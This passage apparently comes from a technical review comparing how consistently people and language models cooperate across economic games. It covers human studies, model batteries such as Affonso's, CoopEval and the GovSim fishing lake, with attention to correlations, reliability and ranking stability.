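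*Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?* (Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the same people played two prisoner's dilemmas, both roles of a trust game, a dictator game and a faith game, which also tests trust. Any two games were several months apart, to reduce the chance that people would carry over their behaviour from one to the next. The study found strong consistency across the games, which supports the idea of a general pro-social disposition more strongly than the small correlations in the four-country study do.

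### Which decisions go together

In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had 72 people at a British university play four games once each, with £20 at stake in each game. They kept the 61 people whose answers were consistent enough to analyse. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the experimenters picked one game at random and paid everyone for it.

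In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. Each person chose in both roles, so the researchers could separate cooperating first, which is a risk, from returning cooperation, which costs £3 for certain. In their version of the dictator game, people chose repeatedly between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and an equal payment to both, from £0 to £20 each. The smallest equal payment a person preferred shows how much they would give up for equality. The other two games were an ultimatum game and a two-person public goods game.

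| Pair of decisions | Correlation | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning cooperation, and offer in the ultimatum game | 0.49 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Returning cooperation, and cooperating first | 0.43 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Returning cooperation, and public goods contribution | 0.41 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Returning cooperation, and giving up money for equality | 0.34 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
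| Cooperating first, and public goods contribution | 0.24 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Prisoner's dilemma, and public goods contribution | 0.13 | 456 | Reigstad and colleagues, Norway |
| Prisoner's dilemma, and dictator game | 0.05 | 915 | Reigstad and colleagues, Norway |
| Smallest acceptable ultimatum offer, and public goods contribution | 0.07 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
| Smallest acceptable ultimatum offer, and cooperating first | -0.03 | 61 | Blanco and colleagues |
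| Punishing the least generous player, and public goods contribution | 0.05 | 95 | Reigstad and colleagues, Norway |

Returning another player's cooperation correlates with nearly every other generous choice, but those other choices correlate much more weakly with one another. The average correlation across all 13 pairs of decisions from different games in the British study is about 0.18. The higher correlations are also imprecise. With 61 people, the 95 per cent interval around 0.41 is roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

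Blanco and colleagues think that contributions and offers depend mostly on reciprocity and on whether people expect it from others, and less on a pure taste for equality. Expectations could also explain why people who return cooperation tend to cooperate first. In what psychologists call a consensus effect, people who would return a favour assume that others would too, which makes the first move seem less risky. If expectations do explain this, two of a person's decisions can correlate because both depend on the same belief about other players, even if generosity plays no part in either. A model's choices may likewise depend as much on its guess about its partner as on its own inclinations.

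The smallest offer a person would accept in the ultimatum game was almost unrelated to that person's contributions, first moves and willingness to give up money for equality. It did correlate at 0.40 with the person's own offer, which a consensus effect would explain, since people who would reject a low offer expect others to reject one too. However, people who behaved selfishly in every other game also tended to accept lower offers. In Norway, punishing the least generous player correlated only with the sharing decision people had made just before it, not with their behaviour in the earlier games.

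In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people in London play seven one-shot games and paid them for one chosen at random. Of the 24 distinct pairs of decisions, 16 correlated significantly (the paper counts each pair twice and gives 32 of 48). Thirteen of these correlations were positive, three of them above 0.4. The negative ones all involved accepting an offer in the ultimatum game, so people who rejected offers tended to give more in the other games. But in one of the two ultimatum decisions, everyone was offered £5 out of £10, and about 14 per cent refused. Refusing an equal split can't be a punishment for unfairness, and some of those people may have misunderstood the game. A benchmark that averages ultimatum game rejections into a cooperation score is probably mixing two tendencies that are only loosely related in people.

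Differences between the games may explain much of this. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of how personality traits relate to behaviour in six games, including the commons dilemma, in which players draw on a shared stock. Across the games, correlations between individual traits and helpful behaviour ranged from -0.18 to 0.26. They suggest that a trait influences behaviour only when the situation lets people act on it, for example by giving them a chance to exploit someone or to reciprocate. People who differ only in how well they repay kindness would behave the same in the dictator game, where the other player has done nothing to reciprocate, but differently when moving second in the prisoner's dilemma.

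Yet people sometimes reverse their preferences even between very similar games. In *Cooperation in public goods games*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019) gave people a public goods game and a simple cooperate-or-defect choice, with matched incentives and the participant moving second in both. A person's average cooperation in one task predicted their average in the other, but 28 per cent of responses clearly contradicted the preference shown in the other task. The researchers still consider cooperativeness an individual trait, like risk aversion. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* covers the widest range of situations, with ten that include division of labour, coordination and demands in bargaining. Individuals were consistent across them, and the different aspects of cooperation correlated with one another, which conflicts with a strict version of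 the separate-traits account.

### Similar averages, different people

Researchers often compare games by their averages, which Blanco and colleagues show can be misleading. They tested a popular theory by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others (envy) or more than others (guilt). They calculated each person's envy from the smallest offer the person would accept, and guilt from choices between £20 for that person alone and an equal payment for both players. They then used the two numbers to predict how the same person would play the other games.

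The theory predicted that 30 of the 61 people would cooperate on the first move of the prisoner's dilemma if they knew how much guilt the others felt. In fact 21 did, a difference small enough to be chance. But the theory did not predict which people would cooperate, since 10 of the 30 it expected to cooperate did so, as did 11 of the 31 it expected to defect.

On the second move, by contrast, the theory got the total badly wrong but had some success in predicting which individuals would exploit a cooperative partner. It predicted that 20 people would, and 38 did. Of the 20 predicted exploiters, 16 did exploit, compared with 22 of the other 41, though that difference is only marginally significant.

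For models, this means that average cooperation rates reveal little about whether two benchmarks rank models the same way. If a group of models cooperates 60 per cent of the time in both a prisoner's dilemma and a fishery game, the models that cooperate most in one game may not be those that cooperate most in the other.

About a third of Blanco and colleagues' 61 participants were either generous in all of four decisions or selfish in all four. Nine made an equal offer in the ultimatum game, cooperated on both moves of the prisoner's dilemma, and gave at least half their money in the public goods game. Eleven were selfish in all four decisions, and the other 41 were generous in some and selfish in others.

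### Games and behaviour outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also tested whether the games predict what people do when they don't know they are in an experiment. On a separate day, participants left the laboratory one at a time and met a research assistant. Depending on the session, he asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Only one of the 48 correlations between game decisions and these behaviours was significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Some correlations were positive and others negative, with no visible pattern. The games were little better at predicting participants' reports of past helpfulness, with no correlation above 0.2.

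This is weaker evidence of no relationship than it appears. Each person met only one request, so a comparison with any single request includes at most 73 people, and about half that for the game decisions that only half the participants made. Only the comparisons that pool the three collections for money include more, at most 180. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.2 would produce a significant result less than a third of the time. In the box-carrying test, 88 per cent of people agreed to help, so there was little variation for any game to predict.

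The journal version of Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's study, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. According to a summary from LSE, where they ran their experiment, only about a third of the correlations that earlier studies reported between games and field behaviour were significant (*Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*). In the published results of their own experiment, one in forty correlations was significant, and none was after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

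Measurement error is part of the reason games correlate weakly with helpful behavior. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. Each game had a low correlation with any single act, but the games predicted helpfulness much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. This qualifies the 2015 result, which one of the same researchers obtained with one-shot games and a single request per person.

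Practice can also change what a game measures. McAuliffe and colleagues had 276 people play six rounds each of the dictator game and both roles of the trust game for small sums. They extracted the part all the decisions had in common and compared it with questionnaires about altruism, trust and trustworthiness filled in by the participants and by people who knew them. In the first session, the common part correlated moderately with both sets of answers. When 200 of the participants played again at least a week later, it no longer significantly predicted either set. Decisions were as consistent within the second session as within the first, so noise is not an obvious explanation. The researchers suggest that once people have experience with the games, the games measure something other than everyday cooperativeness.

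It isn't settled which everyday behaviour the games ought to predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 named a real setting to which the games might apply. Of those 34, 32 per cent named social and household life, the most common setting, 21 per cent named charity, and only 9 per cent (three papers) named negotiation. Economists who use these games therefore rarely present them as models of the bargaining that AI agents may do.

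### Using the human results to judge models

In the larger human studies, people's behavior in two cooperation games usually correlates at between 0.05 and 0.3. That is a low standard, but a typical study of models is too small to check whether models meet it. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. If the true correlation between two games were 0.2, roughly what it is in people, a study of that size would detect it about one time in six, and its estimate would then be at least twice the true value. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 200 independent models. Human studies easily reach that size, and their participants are far more independent of each other than models from the same developer are.

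The human correlations are also low partly because most people played each game only once. An experimenter can run a model hundreds of times and average away most of the randomness in its choices. If models' tendency to cooperate were as general as people's, their averaged scores should correlate more strongly than 0.2. Human studies that combine many rounds are a fairer comparison.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as one participant. A person brings the same upbringing, habits and need for money to all four games. People also remember what they did in the last game and may want to be consistent, which is why Yamagishi and colleagues waited months between games. A model that starts each game in a new conversation has no record of the others, so its choices can't agree for that reason. But its prompt may make it a profit-seeking trader in one benchmark and a member of a fishing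 village in the next, and a weak correlation between the two could come from the roles. If every game instead tells models to maximise points, the games may rank models similarly only because they all measure how closely models follow that instruction.

Researchers could quickly get samples as large as the human ones by treating each combination of model and role as a separate participant, but different roles given to one model are not separate individuals. A high correlation across these combinations would show that a role has similar effects in different games. It could appear even if the models, with no role assigned, ranked differently in each game.

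## Many small games played by the same models

For language models, the closest equivalent to having one group of people play several games is a battery, in which the same models play many games under a single procedure. Affonso's battery, from April 2026, covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games in eight categories. Ten games concern cooperation, six concern coordination, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, and five test strategic depth, or how many steps ahead a player reasons. The rest cover trust, fairness, negotiation, risk and competition (mostly auctions). The models made 826,990 decisions across 51,906 plays of these games.

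The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Their trust scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models were much more alike in coordination, where scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and in strategic depth, where they ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For the 25 cooperation rates it works out at about 0.52.

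Affonso's explanation is that all developers train their models on similar text, which teaches them the same logic and mathematics, and that each developer's later training then shapes cooperation differently. The battery can't confirm this because it only tests finished models, and Affonso acknowledges that it doesn't establish the causal mechanism. The paper also claims that capability test scores can't predict a model's cooperation, but it doesn't report how cooperation correlates with any such test.

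### Ten games behind one cooperation rate

Each model's cooperation rate is an average over all ten cooperation games, although Affonso sometimes labels it a prisoner's dilemma rate. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The others are a commons game, the diner's dilemma (a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish) and the El Farol bar problem (going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 per cent of people go). The paper doesn't report rates for the separate games, so it can't show whether the models that contribute most to the public goods also cooperate most in the prisoner's dilemma. A claim about a general disposition to cooperate needs that comparison. Affonso says the full dataset is public, so others could make it.

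The games also carry unequal weight in the average. The nine advanced models played only against programs, and the battery has 13 of these for the prisoner's dilemma but only a few for most other games. Playing four versions of the prisoner's dilemma once against each of the 13 programs makes 52 games. Claude Opus 4.6's rate is based on 72 cooperation games, so probably about 70 per cent of them were prisoner's dilemmas. The sixteen cheaper models also played each other, which changes the mix. They played different numbers of games, from 1,529 of all kinds for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the design assigned every model the same number.

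Some of the ten games are doubtful measures of cooperation. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. In the commons game, players harvest from a stock of 100 units, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. The rules don't mention regrowth, so a group that takes less than 70 leaves points unclaimed. In the bar problem, it isn't obvious which choice is cooperative.

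GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time over ten games, so it must have cooperated rarely in every game, unless one contributed very little data. The same holds, more loosely, for GPT-5 Mini at 6.3 per cent. An average in the middle of the range is much less informative about individual games. GPT-4.1 Mini's 38.5 per cent could come from cooperating about that often in every game, or from cooperating in most prisoner's dilemmas and contributing almost nothing in public goods games.

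The ranking also cannot separate models with similar results. The four Claude models at the top lie between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval around each extends at least 6.5 points in both directions, so their order is close to random.

### Reciprocity, forgiveness and the last round

Affonso also breaks down cooperation by the opponent's previous move and, for some models, by round number. The table shows the nine models for which the paper's tables give all four figures.

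| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
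| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Most of the cooperative models return cooperation and almost never forgive a defection, so Affonso compares the Claude models to tit-for-tat. The Gemini 3 models forgive even less, and Affonso compares them to a grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side defects once and then always defects. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defect almost regardless of what the opponent does. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its opponent cooperated (14.3 per cent of the time) than after its opponent defected (22.2 per cent).

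Within this battery, measures that people might all call cooperativeness do not always rank the models the same way. Across all 25 models, the overall cooperation rate correlates strongly with the rate of returning cooperation (ρ = 0.97) but very weakly with the rate of forgiving a defection (ρ of about -0.11). (These and the other correlations in this section were calculated for this reference from the published tables.) Ministral 14B and DeepSeek R1 have the highest forgiveness rates, but both sit in the middle of the table for cooperation. The 0.97 needs some caution because both rates come from the same games. Many of the opponents were programs that repay cooperation, so a model that cooperates regardless of what its opponent does will often be counted as returning cooperation.

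The models also differ in the last round, where nobody can punish a defection. People typically cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of games in round nine and in none in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent. A ranking by last-round cooperation alone would put GPT-5 Nano, at 0.5 per cent, just above Gemini 3 Pro.

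Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, since their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, but allows that they may simply not apply the backward reasoning that favors defection. A plain reciprocator, which only copies its opponent's last move, would also play the final round like the earlier ones. The difference matters a lot for predicting a single deal with a stranger. A model that cooperates for the sake of the future has no reason to do so in a one-off deal, and its overall cooperation rate in a ten-round game would not show this.

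### Cooperation and trust

GPT-5 Nano came last in both the trust games and the cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in trust and was among the leading group in cooperation. The paper gives trust scores for only a few individual models, so the published numbers otherwise allow only a comparison of each developer's average trust score with its average cooperation rate.

| Developer | Models | Average cooperation rate | Average trust score |
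|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60.2% | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| Google | 6 | 35.3% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 0.41 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 29.6% | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 0.59 |

Across the seven developers ρ is only 0.21. Without Meta it is 0.94. Meta's single entry is LLaMA 3.3 70B, which has the highest developer average for trust and the lowest for cooperation. (The cooperation column averages the individual model rates. Affonso's own averages for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are somewhat lower, for reasons the paper doesn't give, and yield correlations of 0.18 and 0.89.)

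Cooperation and trust probably go together among most of these models, but the evidence is seven data points, and LLaMA's contradicts the rest. LLaMA rewards defection and punishes cooperation, so it may be misreading the game, in which case its high trust score could also be a mistake. But excluding it after seeing the result would bias the evidence toward a general trait. Averages over a developer's models also hide disagreement between those models.

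Other categories fit less well. In bargaining, the models' demands did not follow their cooperation rates, and Affonso concludes that the two are separate dimensions.

### How much the developer explains

Affonso calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size, reasoning ability and generation. The supporting table lists averages and ranges for each developer, and Affonso notes in the supplement that the groups are too small for formal tests. In a rough check using the 25 published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between models. With seven groups, many of them small, it would account for about 25 per cent by chance even if developers made no difference.

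Splitting the models into sixteen cheaper and nine advanced ones does nearly as well, accounting for 36 per cent of the variance, where chance would give about 4. The advanced models averaged 55 per cent cooperation and the cheaper ones 30. The advanced models are more capable but also faced different opponents, so the split mixes the two effects. The opponents may not matter much, because Gemini 3 Flash (56.8 per cent) and Gemini 3 Pro (56.2 per cent) were on opposite sides of the split and cooperated at nearly the same rate. Ability is therefore a plausible alternative explanation, at least within some developers' ranges. Anthropic's two cheaper entries, both Haiku, cooperated about 39 to 40 per cent of the time, 30 points less than its larger models.

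The evidence for a developer effect is clearest in the large Claude models. All four cooperate at almost the same rate, reciprocate at almost the same rate, and explain their choices in similar language. Affonso compared the wording of 41,520 pieces of reasoning and found that Anthropic's models clustered together while OpenAI's were scattered. With Anthropic's models excluded, the wording of models from the same developer was no more similar than that of models from different developers.

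### Changes between versions

Affonso found that a model's tendency to cooperate often doesn't persist through even a minor update. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that chose GPT-4o Mini as a purchasing agent because it was cooperative, then upgraded twice to the next small model, would have ended up with an agent that almost always defects.

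These trends are less smooth than Affonso describes. The 33-fold fall at OpenAI is between a Mini model and a Nano model, which is a smaller product. Within the Mini line, the cooperation rate fell eightfold, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent, and within the Nano line it fell from 15.1 to 1.5. OpenAI's larger models show no steady decline, with 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, 23.0 for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 for GPT-5.4. The rise at Google also stopped among its larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

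How well does the ranking of one generation predict the ranking of the next? The battery contains seven product lines with at least two successive versions:

| Product line | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5) | 71.5% (4.6) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5) | 70.9% (4.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 56.2% (3) | 35.7% (3.1) |
| GPT Mini | 38.5% (4.1) | 6.3% (5) |
| Gemini Flash | 28.5% (2.5) | 56.8% (3) |
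| GPT, full size | 23.0% (5.3) | 48.4% (5.4) |
| GPT Nano | 15.1% (4.1) | 1.5% (5) |

The two rankings have a ρ of 0.71, but much of that correlation comes from the Claude lines, which stay at the top. Among the other five lines, ρ is 0.2. The intervals for the larger models are wide (roughly 40 to 57 per cent for GPT-5.4), but not wide enough to explain a change of 25 points. For most developers, a model's cooperation score is therefore a poor guide to its successor's. A correlation between two benchmarks is also less informative if they tested different versions under similar names.

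### What the factor analysis measured

If models had a general tendency to cooperate, a factor analysis of their cooperation rates in different games should find one dominant factor on which all the games load in the same direction. In Affonso's factor analysis, the first factor explained 24.8 per cent of the variance and the second 10.1 per cent. Affonso describes the pair as consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence.

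Instead of cooperation rates, the analysis used five measures for each game: how unpredictable the model's choices were (entropy), how consistent they were, how the model played in round one, how much it changed at the end, and how often it made its most common choice. Several of these don't depend on whether the model cooperates or defects. A model that always cooperates and a model that always defects both have zero entropy and perfect consistency, so a factor built largely on such measures would give them similar scores. Affonso calls the first factor "overall behavioural intensity", which fits this reading better than prosociality does.

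The size of the first factor is also hard to interpret, because 38 games and five measures give up to 190 variables for only 25 models. The result neither supports nor contradicts a general cooperative factor. Applying the same method to the ten games' cooperation rates would test for one, although 25 models would still be a small sample.

### When nearly every model defects

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tests fewer models and examines how the rules around a game change their behaviour. It uses a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the single-choice trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns the lower price minus $2. When both charge $5, either can earn $6 by dropping to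 $4. The other can then do better by dropping to $3, and the same reasoning leads both to $2.

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which entered twice, with and without reasoning. Each combination of models played each game three times.

When the models played each game once with no further rules, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected, including those that answered without reasoning first. Even GPT-4o contributed only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. The models' average score was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation).

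This is a floor effect, and the prisoner's dilemma scores show how it affects a ranking. Two defectors get 1 point each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3. Suppose a model always defects against six opponents (the five other entrants and its own copy), and only GPT-4o ever cooperates, half the time. The model gets 1 point from each of the other five and an average of 2 from GPT-4o, so it averages 7/6, or 1.17, per opponent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored exactly that, and the other three recent entrants scored between 1.06 and 1.28. The differences probably come mostly from chance variation in GPT-4o's choices over a few games, with perhaps a rare act of cooperation by one of the others, so they contain almost no information about which of the five is more cooperative.

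If another benchmark found clear differences among the same models, its ranking would hardly correlate with this one. That wouldn't be evidence against a common trait, because this benchmark can't measure differences below its floor. The instruction to maximise one's own points probably contributes to this floor.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that give a selfish player a reason to cooperate:

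- **Repetition.** The same players keep meeting and see what happened in the last three rounds. In practice every match ran for 15 rounds, and later rounds counted for less in the score, to reflect the 0.8 chance of continuing.
- **Reputation.** Players meet a new, randomly drawn partner each round and see the partner's recent record. In a longer version they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
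- **Mediators.** Each model proposes a mediator, which is a rule for acting on behalf of players who hand it their decision. The models vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts.** Each model proposes payments between the players that depend on their choices. The models vote again, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it.

The paper proves that each mechanism can sustain cooperation among perfectly selfish players, though repetition and the longer form of reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds. In all the proofs, players cooperate because everyone would fall back to defection if anyone deviated.

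In practice, the mechanisms differed widely. The group average rose from 0.07 to 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, but only to 0.32 with the short reputation record and 0.23 with the long one. When partners changed every round, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated last time than with partners who had no record yet. In a simulated population where better-earning models gradually replaced worse ones, the average after 1,000 steps was close to 1 with repetition, mediators and contracts. Without a mechanism, the average fell because GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated, was the first to lose population share.

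Another language model classified the reasons the models gave, and self-interest was the most common partial justification, even for cooperating. Under these mechanisms, a high score means a model recognised when cooperation served its own interest. The authors describe the benchmark as a signal of "cooperation-oriented reasoning capabilities", which is closer to an ability than a disposition to cooperate.

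### Rank agreement within CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues report each model's average points in every game under every mechanism. They don't calculate ρ between pairs of games, but these averages are enough to do so. The table gives the average ρ over the six pairs of games, first with all six entrants and then without GPT-4o. Because ρ is calculated from points, it shows whether the same models do well for themselves in each game, not whether the same models cooperate.

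| Rules | Average ρ between games, all six entrants | Average ρ without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.23 | -0.14 |
| Repetition | 0.33 | -0.05 |
| Reputation, short record | -0.04 | 0.15 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Mediators | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Contracts | 0.53 | 0.43 |

With repetition, the agreement between games came entirely from GPT-4o, which was last in three of the four games and second to last in the other. The other five models kept no common order. Agreement was highest with mediators. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game produced identical rankings, although the top three models in the public goods game were only 0.004 points apart, so some luck was involved. With contracts, agreement was high among the other three games (ρ above 0.9), but they had almost no agreement with the public goods game. Claude came last in that game with 0.85 points,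 less than the 1 point that everyone gets if nobody contributes. The researchers remark that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts. Its score in that game also varied widely, with a reported error of 0.62.

Ranking the entrants by their average over all four games shows whether the order survives a change of mechanism.

| Entrant | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, short record | Reputation, long record | Mediators | Contracts |
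|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Models rank in a similar order under repetition as under mediators and under contracts (ρ = 0.83 for both), and the rankings under the two forms of reputation are equally similar to each other. Between these two groups of mechanisms the order tends to reverse, with correlations from -0.43 to -0.77, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning goes from first place to last.

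The Gemini models' willingness to start by cooperating plausibly explains part of the reversal, since it helped them when the partner stayed and hurt them when the partner changed. In the first round of the public goods game with reputation, before anyone had a record, most models free-rode heavily, but the two Gemini models did not. They earned the fewest points in that game under both forms of reputation, and less than 1 point with the long record. A score based on points can therefore rank a model low because it cooperated.

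The rest of the reversal may be noise. Tewolde and colleagues replayed the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of settings, varying how many past rounds the models saw and how likely another round was. A reliable ranking should survive such small changes. With repetition, the average ρ between pairs of settings was 0.51. With reputation, it was 0.01 for the short record and 0.10 for the long one, so the order in one setting was almost useless for predicting the order in another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning came last in the main experiment under both forms of reputation but first in three of the eight other settings. The random pairing of partners adds variance that the researchers call unavoidable.

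Low reliability may partly explain the weak agreement between games. If every game under repetition were about as reliable as the prisoner's dilemma, at roughly 0.5, two games that measured the same thing would correlate at only about 0.5. The observed 0.33 is not far below that. But with six entrants, two of which are the same model, a single ρ must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so these data are compatible with either a strong common trait or none.

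The choice of score mattered less than the choice of mechanism. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, ranking the models by their earnings in the simulated population gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with ranking them by plain averages. Individual rankings still changed a lot in some cases. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was second best in the initial mix of models and second worst once the population had adapted.

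Tewolde and colleagues also included the stag hunt, which isn't a social dilemma, and the results point towards ability. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If both go for the stag, neither gains by switching, so cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the only risk is that the other hunter doesn't join in. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to settle on the better outcome. The entrants' ranking in the plain stag hunt correlates at 0.83 with their ranking in the dilemmas, both under repetition and under contracts. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this raises doubts about discriminant validity, because the models that did well in the dilemmas may simply be better at finding a profitable joint plan and trusting a partner to find it too.

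### Dilemmas set in realistic scenarios

Both batteries use abstract payoffs, so any agreement between their games could come from the shared format. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the game structures but changes the setting. Its 1,535 high-stakes scenarios are built on the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and similar games, with situations drawn from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers that the other swerve, but the worst outcome is that neither does.

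Using several types of game is useful because the socially best choice needs a different motive in each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player must give up a guaranteed gain. In the stag hunt, a player only needs to expect the other to cooperate, and in chicken, even a purely selfish player will give way if the other seems determined to go straight. A model that pursues only its own interest could do well in the stag hunt and badly in the prisoner's dilemma. If the models ranked the same in all three games, that would suggest a general disposition to cooperate rather than self-interested calculation, though general ability could produce the same pattern.

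Cobben and colleagues found substantial gaps in reliability and report that interventions based on game theory improved socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31 per cent. They also measured how sensitive the models were to game-theoretic framing and to ordering in the prompt. The improvement shows how much behaviour can change, but not whether the models' ranking changes too. Pooling scores across games would make that harder to tell. Affonso classes the stag hunt as coordination, where models scored almost alike, and the prisoner's dilemma as cooperation, where they differed most. A combined score would probably rank models mostly by the prisoner's dilemma, even if the stag hunt were a better guide to the buyer's situation.

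## Shared resources, public goods and team production

In a two-player game, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a larger group this also hurts the members who cooperated. Groups that share a fishery or a budget therefore need other tools, such as talking, agreeing on limits and fining people who exceed them. Researchers have built several tests that give groups of language models some of these tools, and many of them derive from a simulated lake.

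### The GovSim lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running the same model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. A run lasts at most twelve months, and each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately names the amount it wants to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once.
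2. The program announces what each agent took, and the agents discuss it freely in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake has collapsed and nobody can fish again.

The group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, which is 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After a second month at that rate, 20 remain and grow back to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tons, whereas agents who keep to 10 tons a month catch 120 tons each over 12 months. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to preserve the lake if it cares about its long-run catch.

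Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. Piatti and colleagues measured survival time (how many months the resource lasted), the survival rate (the share of runs that lasted all twelve months), each agent's total catch, and over-usage (the percentage of individual harvests above the sustainable threshold). They ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, so each model's survival rate is based on 15 runs. The table shows seven of the thirteen models in their main comparison.

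| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival time | Average catch per agent | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 months | 66.0 | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 months | 58.5 | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 months | 62.4 | 15.7% |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 months | 36.3 | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 months | 31.5 | 27.1% |
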